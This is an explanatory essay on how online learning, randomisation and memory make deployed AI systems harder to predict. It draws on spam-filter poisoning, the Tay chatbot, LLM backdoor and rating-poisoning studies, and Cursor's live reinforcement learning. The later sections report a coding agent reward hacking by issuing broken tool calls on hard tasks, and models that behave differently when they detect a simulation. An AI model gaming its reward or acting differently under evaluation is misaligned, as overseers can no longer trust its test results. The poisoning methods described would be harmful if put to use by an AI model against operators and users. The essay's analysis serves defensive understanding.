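# Online learning and deliberate randomness in deployed AI systems, and the loss of predictability

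## What predictability means, and how learning and randomness reduce it

Online learning updates a model continuously, or in very short cycles, from data it meets in use. Deliberate randomisation means designing a system to choose actions by chance, with set probabilities. Engineers use online learning when conditions change faster than they can rebuild a model by hand. For example, spammers change their wording, and a factory robot may have to sort a part that did not exist when the robot was shipped. Engineers use randomisation mostly against opponents who could exploit a fixed pattern, such as a smuggler who can plan around a patrol that always leaves at nine. Both methods make a system harder to predict. Learning changes the system itself, so the version in operation moves away from the version that was tested. If a system instead follows a fixed random rule, anyone who knows the rule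 can still work out how often each action will occur, but not which action will come next.

### Predictable to whom, about what, how far ahead

Predictability is the degree to which somebody can answer the question posed in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022): what will an AI system do? The question covers correct results as well as errors. A machine that fails every time is perfectly predictable. A system with no detectable fault in its design may still produce a formally correct outcome that nobody wanted and nobody could have foreseen at the time of deployment.

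*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states the usual expectation that an AI system should do what people anticipate, and do so for intelligible reasons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) draws on that study to explain that predictability depends on how well the people involved can understand the system and on the surroundings in which it works, so an engineer cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed.

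*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this dependence into a formula. Slightly simplified, it defines the unpredictability Q of a system as

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V(t+h) | H(t)), v ) ]

where the minimum runs over all forecasting methods p̂ that a budget b allows (so much data, so much computing power). Each method looks at the history H up to the present time t and gives probabilities for some outcome V, h steps ahead. Then the outcome v arrives, and a scoring rule S penalises the forecast according to how far it was off. Q is the average penalty that even the best of the affordable forecasters cannot avoid. With a larger budget Q may fall, although the system has not changed in the least.

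The outcome V in this formula is usually a result such as a correct answer or a safe arrival, and seldom every movement the system makes. The paper's example is six car-driving systems that all average 62.5 percent. System A does worse as roads get more winding, so a forecaster who knows the road can predict its performance fairly well. Fog affects system B in the same way. Predicting C and D requires knowing both the road and the fog, while neither fact helps much with E and F. A passenger can therefore learn very little about a particular trip from a system's average score.

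A claim that a system is predictable needs to specify who is predicting and with what information, what they are predicting, and how far ahead. If a guard rolls dice on Sunday to set the week's rounds, then on Monday the guard can predict all of them, but a burglar cannot. Whether a patrol goes out tomorrow, how many go out this quarter, and whether theft falls are separate questions about the same rule. The last is the hardest to answer because it also depends on the thieves. Commanders have to anticipate effects of this kind when they use a weapon. A usable definition of predictability is therefore the degree to which a given person, with given information, can say beforehand what a system will do over a stated period.

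### What learning does to a test

A trained model is in essence a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. The simplest rule for online learning changes them a little after every new example:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇loss

The loss is the model's error on the latest example. The gradient, ∇loss, points in the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that error fastest. The minus sign moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) calls learning "online" only when exactly one data point arrives per update. Its case is an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from a human's demonstrations. When the model's confidence is low, the robot prompts the human to do the task and learns from the result. As the model becomes more accurate, the robot acts alone more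 often.

Under this rule, θ(1) depends on θ(0) and the first example, θ(2) depends on θ(1) and the second example, and so on. The model at time t therefore depends on its starting parameters and on every example it has been trained on since, in order. Testing θ(0) covers only the first model in this sequence.

For example, suppose an alarm sounds whenever a reading exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 50 and adjusts to local conditions by moving 5 percent of the way towards each reading. (This is the rule above, with half the squared distance between reading and threshold as the loss, and η = 0.05.) After n readings of 100, the threshold is 100 − 50 × 0.95ⁿ. It is just above 70 after ten such readings and about 75.6 after fourteen. A reading of 70 set off the alarm on the day of the test, but after ten readings of 100 it no longer does, even though the alarm is not faulty and nobody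 has adjusted it.

The order of the readings also affects the threshold. Suppose the alarm receives fourteen readings of 100 and fourteen of 50. If the 50s come first, they leave the threshold unchanged, and the 100s then raise it to 75.6. If the 100s come first, the 50s then lower it to about 62.5. An inspector who knew only how many readings of each value the alarm had received could not tell which threshold it had. The tested value also matters less over time. The threshold is a weighted average, and the tested value makes up 49 percent of it after fourteen readings and 1 percent after ninety.

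Much of the alarm's behaviour is still predictable. Anyone who has the rule and a full log of readings can compute the threshold exactly. Even without the log, if every reading lies between 0 and 100, fourteen readings cannot move the threshold below 24.4 or above 75.6. These limits form a crude operating envelope, a stated range within which the system's behaviour must stay whatever it learns or draws at random. An attacker using data poisoning, which means feeding in readings chosen to change the alarm's later behaviour, could move the threshold anywhere within that range but not outside it.

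Neural networks do not have such clear limits. They have millions or billions of parameters, and a small change to those parameters may change the output a lot, or change it on inputs nobody was checking. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even benign updates can have severe side effects, such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The paper's remedy, which resembles the alarm's envelope, is to compute in advance a region of parameter values within which the model is guaranteed to meet a given specification, and to confine learning to that region. A region containing only the original parameters would be safe but would allow no learning, and the difficulty is making the region large enough to be useful.

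There is some evidence that order matters in large systems as it does in the alarm. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for driving planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. It updates a deployed planner on logs of real driving, one group of scenarios at a time. The best way of updating depended far more on the order of the groups than on the random seed of the training run. The benchmark tests each version both open-loop, where the planner's choices have no effect on what comes next, and closed-loop, where they do. For one planner, PlanTF, the final model did better than the deployed one on an open-loop error measure in half of the core runs, but worse on every closed-loop score. These are batch updates and not online learning in Rimawi's sense, but they suggest that testing again after each change may not restore predictability, because the new test may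 give the wrong result.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026), on language models that update their own weights, argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off. These documents all refer to one specific set of weights, so they no longer cover the operator's model once it has updated itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that plan with a learned simulation of their surroundings, adds that a successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe.

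It is less clear how much retesting this requires. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists online adaptation among the changes that can invalidate a safety claim about a robot without anyone noticing. It does not recommend full recertification after every observation, because a minor change may need only a few targeted tests. That seems reasonable when somebody can recognise the change as minor, but the alarm's steps were all minor, and the largest moved the threshold by 2.5 points.

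### What randomness hides, and what it leaves in view

A mixed strategy is a rule that gives each available action a probability and then draws the action accordingly. Let a dispatcher send out a patrol with probability 0.3 each day, independently of all other days. (Which probability is best against a clever opponent is a question for game theory.) The standard measure of the uncertainty in such a draw is its entropy,

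−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

where a certainty would have 0 bits and the toss of a fair coin has 1. The patrol is nearly as uncertain as the coin. A smuggler who bets on "no patrol" every day will be right 70 percent of the time, and years of watching will not get him any further.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a biased coin with the same odds, landing heads seven times in ten. Even a forecaster who knows the odds exactly and has unlimited computing power incurs an average penalty of 0.21 on the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened. On the logarithmic score the average penalty is 0.61, which is the patrol's 0.88 bits in other units. For a deterministic system, the lowest possible penalty on either score is in principle zero.

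Over 100 days, the expected number of patrols is 100 × 0.3 = 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6. In about 95 percent of 100-day periods, the count will be between 21 and 39. Over 1,000 days, the expected number is 300, with a standard deviation of 14.5, so the share of days with a patrol tends to get closer to 30 percent as the period gets longer. The patrol days themselves are as hard to predict as before, and the full sequence of 100 days has 88 bits of entropy, but a manager budgeting for fuel only needs to predict the number of patrols.

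An auditor can also check the frequencies. Forty-five patrols in 100 days would be more than three standard deviations above the expected 30, and good reason to suspect that the dispatcher has stopped following the rule. These calculations assume that the probability really is 0.3 and that the draws are independent. The draws are not independent if the dispatcher avoids sending the same crew out two days in a row.

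The alarm is therefore easy to predict one reading ahead, when its threshold can move by at most 2.5 points, and gets harder to predict with each further reading. Tomorrow's patrol, by contrast, is the hardest to predict, and the patrol's average gets easier to predict over longer periods.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) applies the older distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty to the users of AI systems. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could know, for example because one has made too few observations. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the thing itself, so a person may understand a die completely and still not know what it will show. The patrol is an aleatory case and the alarm is an epistemic one. Watching for longer usually reduces epistemic uncertainty, but when a system learns online, the old observations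 describe a version that no longer exists.

People seem to be poor at noticing unpredictability that comes from randomness. Schuff and colleagues built a simple program that judged restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up a score for each word, and in two versions they added random noise to the scores. Participants saw 20 examples, including repeated sentences that could reveal inconsistent verdicts, then predicted the program's verdict on new sentences and rated how predictable they found it. More noise made their predictions worse but did not lower their predictability ratings. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, and the program was far simpler than a current language model, so we can't conclude much from the size of the effect. Still, a system may behave randomly even if its operator reports that it "feels predictable".

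*What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warns of "uncontrolled non-determinism" in generative AI and considers such systems highly unsuitable for weapons. The patrol's randomness was controlled, because the dispatcher chose the 0.3 and wrote it down. When a system's output varies for reasons nobody set and with probabilities nobody knows, nobody can give an estimate like the patrol's 30 give or take 4.6.

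### Exploration

Exploration combines learning and randomness by trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn from the results. A system that always takes the action with the best record so far may keep missing a better one, because it gathers no data on actions it does not take. The common fix is to have the system occasionally choose an action at random instead.

Suppose a news site has two headlines for a story, A and B, and A has the better record at first. On 90 percent of visits the site shows the headline with the better record, and on the other 10 percent it picks one of the two at random, so B appears on 5 percent of visits. If readers prefer B, its record will eventually overtake A's, and its share will jump from 5 percent to 95. The timing depends on which visits happen to show B and who is reading. The probability that B does not appear in the first 20 visits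 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Two identical copies of the site, started at the same time, may therefore show different front pages a few hours later.

The calculation that worked for the patrol fails here because the probabilities themselves change, partly by chance. The data the system collects depend on chance, and the system then changes in response to those data. Someone who knows the rule can still predict that each headline will have at least a 5 percent chance of being shown on any given visit, but not which of the two will have the 95 percent chance.

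### Four kinds of change after release

Not every system that somebody describes as "learning" learns while in use, and the differences matter for what a test is worth.

A locked model has parameters that do not change between approved releases. If it chooses its actions at random, the probability of each action for a given input also stays the same. Test results for a locked model therefore apply to the deployed model as long as its inputs resemble those in the test.

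With periodic retraining, developers update the model offline at intervals and check each new version before releasing it. Behaviour changes in steps, and between steps developers have a fixed version that they can examine, compare with the last one and, if necessary, roll back to an earlier saved version. The check is the weak point of this method, as with the driving planners.

A system that learns online may change too quickly for testers to examine any one version. They can still examine the update rule, the limits on it and the kind of data the system is likely to receive. Operators can roll the system back if they have saved copies, but they must then decide when the trouble began.

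Accumulating memory changes a system's behaviour without changing its parameters. The system stores notes, past conversations or documents and later puts them back into its own input, so its behaviour changes even though the model file is still identical to the one that passed the test. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* simplifies its formula for systems without memory by dropping the history H, leaving only the present request, system and user. Its example is GPT-4 with a fixed context and a user, Alice, who also carries nothing over from one request to the next. If the system stores notes on Alice, the simplification no longer applies.

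Most language models do not learn online for now. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the largely static nature of the current generation to catastrophic forgetting. It also predicts that progress on this problem would cause difficulties for rules that attach to a model at release, since a model that was safe then might drift, either because malicious users poison its data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. "Static" refers to the parameters, however. A product may well combine a fixed model with a growing memory and replace the model with a retrained one every few months, which leaves its operator with several kinds of change to track at once.

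### Opacity and a changing world

A system with fixed parameters, no memory and no randomness can still surprise people, partly because it can be opaque. Anyone with access to a large network's parameters can inspect them, but that doesn't tell a person what the network will do with an untried input. The formula for Q allows for this. Q is zero for a deterministic system if the forecaster may use any computable method, but it can be above zero for real forecasters, who have limited computation. Opacity is a limit on the observer that better tools or more patience can reduce. It also makes learning harder to deal with, because an observer who cannot interpret the parameters cannot interpret changes to them either.

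The other reason is that the world changes around the system. Suppose an observer has watched an AI system make decisions in one environment, and part of that environment then changes in an unspecified way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that if the system has information that a change has occurred, the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. Knowing more about the change helps the observer, but not always enough. In one of the paper's examples, developers built a medical system mostly on data from young patients, and a hospital is considering it for older ones. Even if the observer knows some details of how the two groups differ, the paper's bound does not guarantee that the observer could rule out any of the system's options.

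A changing world is also the best argument against locking everything. *Position* (2026) argues for continual learning in deployed systems that learn by trial and error, and disputes that a fixed, thoroughly tested policy is safer. As conditions move away from those of the test, such a policy either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This is right wherever conditions do change, and a spam filter left unchanged for five years would work poorly. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which finds certification of a pre-deployment snapshot a bad fit for systems that change, lists both shifting environments and updated models as reasons why the evidence becomes outdated, and it matters a great deal to an operator which one is responsible. When a locked model without memory or randomness starts to behave oddly, the cause is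 in its inputs or the equipment around it. With a model that learns online, the cause may also be a change in the model itself, including something it learned from its inputs weeks earlier.

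## Spam filters and the Tay chatbot: learning from hostile users

When a system that learns in use starts to misbehave, its operator has to ask what it learned and who supplied the data, because some of the suppliers may want it to fail. Spam filters are an easy target for data poisoning because they learn from mail, much of which spammers write. They are also easy to study, because researchers can rerun a filter on old mail as often as they like.

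In 2006 people still disagreed about whether spammers could poison statistical filters by adding random words to their messages. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined the common claim that they could. Two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) measured what a hostile sender could do to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

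### How a sender changes the scores

SpamBayes labels each message as spam, legitimate or unsure. It starts by giving every word w a score based on the mail in its training set:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. If half the training set is spam, the score is the fraction of spam among messages containing the word. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, picks at most 150 words with scores far from 0.5, and combines their scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate and one scoring above 0.9 counts as spam.

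Suppose a company trains the filter on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "turbine" occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and 5 of the spam messages, so its score is 5/55, or about 0.09. A hostile sender then gets 101 messages containing "turbine" into the training set, all labelled as spam. The score rises to about 0.68, so the word now counts as evidence of spam. The score of a word such as "the", which is common in both kinds of mail, hardly changes. The attack therefore most distorts the scores of the less common words that distinguish the company's own mail.

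The attack works even if a careful employee sorts the mail by hand, because the attack messages really are spam and would be labelled correctly. The sender only needs the company to train on the mail it receives. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would do so at intervals, for example weekly, which makes this periodic retraining rather than online learning in the strict sense.

### What 1 percent of the training mail did

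The experiment used a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on the mail of the energy company Enron with spam added. In the main test, the filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker could write any message body but could not control the headers. In a dictionary attack, each hostile message contained a huge list of words, so that almost any legitimate message would share some of them. One list was an English dictionary, and another held the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

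With 101 hostile messages, about 1 percent of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. At that point most users would be better off without the filter. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The attack was less subtle than the figure of 1 percent suggests, because its messages were very long. At 2 percent of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set, so a check on message length would probably have caught it. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks, but did not test this.

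A focused attack is much smaller. The attacker guesses some of the words in one message the victim will receive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing those words. In a test on 20 target messages, guessing 30 percent of the words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets. The rest of the victim's mail would look much the same as before, so the victim might never notice.

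The researchers also tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the results much worse. It caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. However, the operator has to repeat the comparison five times for every incoming message, and the defence could not distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack aims to make the filter misclassify a message that has not arrived yet, so testing on old mail does not reveal the harm.

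The second defence resets the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam each time the filter is trained. The idea is that an attack raises the scores of all mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. With this defence the filter never labelled legitimate messages as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1 percent of the training mail, so users would have had to sort most of the spam themselves.

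As with the alarm threshold, anyone with the formula and the training mail can compute SpamBayes' scores exactly. But to predict what the filter will do after the next retraining, the operator has to predict what mail strangers will send. Those strangers partly determine how the filter behaves, and some may choose their messages to change its scores.

Attackers have also done this outside the laboratory. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how spammers tried to mislead Google's Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted to get spam through the filter, whereas the SpamBayes attack aimed to block legitimate mail. Bursztein gives no figure for how far any of the attempts moved the filter.

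### Tay

The best-known story about a system corrupted by its users is that of Tay, an experimental chatbot, but it is much less well documented than the SpamBayes experiment. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay on 23 March 2016, and it was meant to talk on Twitter like a young American. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, its developers had built it from anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians. Tay's website carried the promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

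Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down on Thursday (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016), after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in a blog post (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that it then posted about drugs.

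People usually tell the story of Tay as one about learning. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) stated as fact that the model had trained on the offensive messages people sent it.

But Tay also had a much simpler feature that repeated whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". A report carried by Zeus News found that many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of this kind. Walker (2016) also distinguished the command from Tay's learning, but thought that both had played a part. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argued that Tay had been "backdoored, not turned". It attributed the command to a leftover rule from an older chatbot library, and the disaster to poor quality control. Outside analysts inferred this explanation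 from Tay's behaviour, not from Microsoft's code.

Copying can't explain everything Tay said. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay may have learned that answer from users after launch, but it could also have come from the public data used to build Tay, or from a stock reply that happened to fit. The promise on the website is ambiguous too. It went on to say that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", which could mean remembering things about one user without changing how Tay spoke to everyone else. These accounts don't show what share of the 96,000 tweets was learned and what share was repeated, so I'd treat Tay as weak evidence about online learning.

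Whether Tay was repeating offensive messages on command or had learned to be offensive would have mattered to Microsoft. A "repeat after me" rule does not change with use, and an engineer can delete it in an afternoon. If Tay had learned to be offensive, it might have insulted people who had not prompted it to, and Microsoft would have needed to roll it back to a version from before the abuse.

Either way, Microsoft failed to predict its users, though it had made some attempt to. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that, according to company sources, Tay had filters for vulgarity and similar content. Lee said in his apology that Tay would return only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent", a condition that concerns people more than software.

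### Poisoning a model that keeps updating

SpamBayes and Tay are now history, but recent work suggests that the underlying problem does not disappear with better models. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from one batch of data after another. In slightly simplified form, each update chooses the parameters θ(t) that minimise

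loss on the newest batch + ½H‖θ − θ(t−1)‖²

The second term penalises moving away from the previous model, and H sets the weight of the penalty. A large H protects the model from a poisoned batch but also stops it from following real changes in the world, and an infinite H would stop it from changing at all.

Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker can shift the data in a constant share of all batches, there are cases in which no choice of H guarantees that the model settles on the right answer, even if the size of each shift is limited. This is because the defender can't distinguish the poison from a genuine change in the data. The result describes the worst case, so a model under such an attack may still succeed, but a defender who wants a guarantee has to assume something about the attacker.

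One such assumption is that attacks are rare. Even then, an unusually large update alone doesn't reveal an attack, because it might come from a poisoned batch pulling the model away or a clean batch pulling it back after earlier poisoning. Hu and Duan's solution compares each update with the previous one in a way that cancels out the influence of older batches. If the attacker poisons only a finite number of batches, the model still converges.

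Some systems are also vulnerable because they store a selection of old examples and train on them again at every update to avoid catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a paper on software that detects attacks on computer networks, points out that a stored example with a false label does damage each time it is reused. An attacker can therefore affect repeated updates by getting one bad example into the store.

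### Do filters, caps and held-back tests solve it?

Operators can filter the incoming data, limit how much any one user can contribute, and test each new version on examples kept out of training before releasing it. Bursztein recommends limits and tests of this kind. They clearly help, though how much depends on the attack.

Filtering works best when poisoned data look unusual. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a malware detector that retrains on incoming files. They altered malicious programs to look more like harmless ones while still working, labelled them as harmless, and added them to the training data. In the most damaging version, these files made up 2.85 percent of the training data, and the share of malware the detector caught fell from about 95 to 86 percent. The same files did no harm when they were labelled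 correctly.

The filter used by Dolejš and colleagues admitted a file to the training set only if three models all agreed. It stopped 95.6 percent of the most heavily altered files, but it also rejected 15.5 percent of clean data. Losing that clean data could matter more if it consists mostly of unfamiliar files, since the reason for retraining is to learn new kinds of file. The most lightly altered files did the most damage, although the researchers report that this kind of alteration is also easy to detect. They tested only one round of poisoning, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker continues for months.

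Many filters also rely on poisoned examples being a small minority. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this makes most standard defences unsuitable for models that learn in stages. An attacker may control most of the training data in one stage, even if that data is a tiny part of what the model is trained on over its lifetime.

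Poisoned data may sometimes contain nothing that a filter can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one language model to favour a target such as the United Kingdom while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer in which they could detect the preference and trained other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably prevented this, including a filter based on exact knowledge of how the attack worked and the use of another model to reword every answer. However, in most of these experiments all the training data were poisoned, and the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell, so it is less of a threat to a system that learns from a large and mostly honest public.

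Limits on each user's contribution should help most against attacks of that kind, which depend on the poisoned share of the data. Other attacks seem to depend on the number of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were not enough. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training that adapts a finished model.

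Users may not need to write the training text. Some companies retrain their chatbots on users' upvotes and downvotes, and *AI Integrity* (2026) describes these ratings as a way to poison a model without inside access. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* by getting small open models to produce false statements and then upvoting them. One model chose a false financial headline over the true answer in 34 percent of multiple-choice questions before the attack, and in 73 percent after training on 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

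A cap of ten ratings per user would stop one person from supplying those 100 ratings, but not somebody with ten accounts. Accounts are for sale, and Bursztein says widespread rate limits are a major reason that market exists. The effect was much weaker when the models had to answer in their own words. In one preliminary run, half of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, but only 16 percent of these answers contained the false claim.

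*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a different training method that may offer firmer protection. Other things being equal, the number of votes an attacker needs in each round grows with the square root of the number of users, so with 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many votes. This limit is proven to hold even against an attacker who knows the whole system. But the required share of the votes falls as the system grows, so the protection still depends on how hard it is to get extra accounts.

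Held-back tests detect damage to what they measure but can miss other damage. A test set of ordinary mail would have exposed the dictionary attack on SpamBayes immediately, but it would probably have missed the focused attack. Souly and colleagues' models behaved normally unless the trigger phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have had little chance of finding the problem. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same while the models learned false claims.

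Whether an operator notices poisoning also depends on the measure used. In the malware experiment, a standard measure of how well the detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones stayed at 0.99 after the poisoning. The detector had mostly become more lenient, so it missed more malware but also raised fewer false alarms. An operator who checked only this measure would have released it.

Bursztein also suggests running the old and new versions of the filter on the same traffic and comparing their decisions. This can reveal changes that a fixed test set doesn't cover, but the operator has to decide whether each change is an attack or the filter adapting as it should. A slow attack may also keep every difference small, like the steps of the alarm threshold.

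If the operator finds poisoned data, further training on clean data may help. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text slowly weakened one of their planted behaviours, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. Rolling back to an earlier version is quicker, but if the system stores old examples, the operator must also remove the poison from the store, or the next update will train on it again.

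## Coding assistants retrained on their users' reactions

Users can also push a learning system in an unwanted direction without meaning any harm. Programmers accept some of an AI coding assistant's suggestions, delete others and complain when it breaks something, and its maker can train it on these reactions. If the reactions are a poor guide to what the programmers need, the assistant will learn the wrong thing.

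Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, has described this kind of training in unusual detail. SpaceX recently bought the company, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Two of Cursor's models have learned from users' live reactions: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that reads files, changes code and runs commands. The figures for both come from Anysphere.

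### Tab and the two-hour cycle

Cursor Tab makes a prediction whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the model when to show nothing, rather than adding a second model to filter out weak suggestions. In RL, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well.

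In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p is above 25 percent. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion when it has better than a one in four chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

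To improve the model, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. Let π(a|s,θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s (here, the state of the programmer's code), let R be the reward, and let J be the average reward. Then

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a) ]

The term ∇log π is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. Suppose the model shows a suggestion half the time in a certain kind of file, and programmers accept it 10 percent of the times it appears. The average reward for showing it is −0.15, so the updates make it rarer. This also reduces exploration, so if programmers later came to want the suggestion, the model would have little data from which to relearn it.

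The E in the formula stands for an average over the actions of the current model. Once an update has changed the parameters, the reactions already collected are responses to an older model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can properly calculate the next step. In September 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day. This pace comes from the training method. Programmers' habits and the code libraries they use also change, but more slowly.

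Jain reports that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Programmers got about as many useful suggestions as before and fewer useless ones, which was the purpose of the reward.

It is harder to know how much of this depended on live training. GitHub, which makes a similar assistant, Copilot, trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each offline, with its own staff and in online experiments. *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for one new model. The products and starting points differ too much for a direct comparison, but a company can evidently raise acceptance without releasing a version every two hours.

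### Composer and the five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer. Most of Composer's training uses simulated coding sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes at length. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who directs the agent is much harder, and the live loop uses real users instead. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently.

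In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer and converts what the users did into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then runs the updated version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark based on its own engineers' coding sessions. If it finds no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and begins the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

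The short cycle makes this online learning, although the check before each release resembles periodic retraining. Jain describes no such check for Tab.

Cursor also ran A/B tests, giving some users the old version and others the new one. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures seem close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence about anything else, such as whether the code is secure.

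The feedback also comes too early to reflect some faults. Most interactions are short, and Composer receives a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a fault in the edit brings down a payment system three weeks later, the outage comes too late to affect the reward or the release check for that version.

### Broken commands and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues report two habits that Composer learned because they raised its reward in training. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

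The first habit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one earns −1, and a proper attempt at some hard task fails nine times in ten. Its average reward is −0.8, so training makes proper attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions become more likely, including broken calls, which are never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed it.

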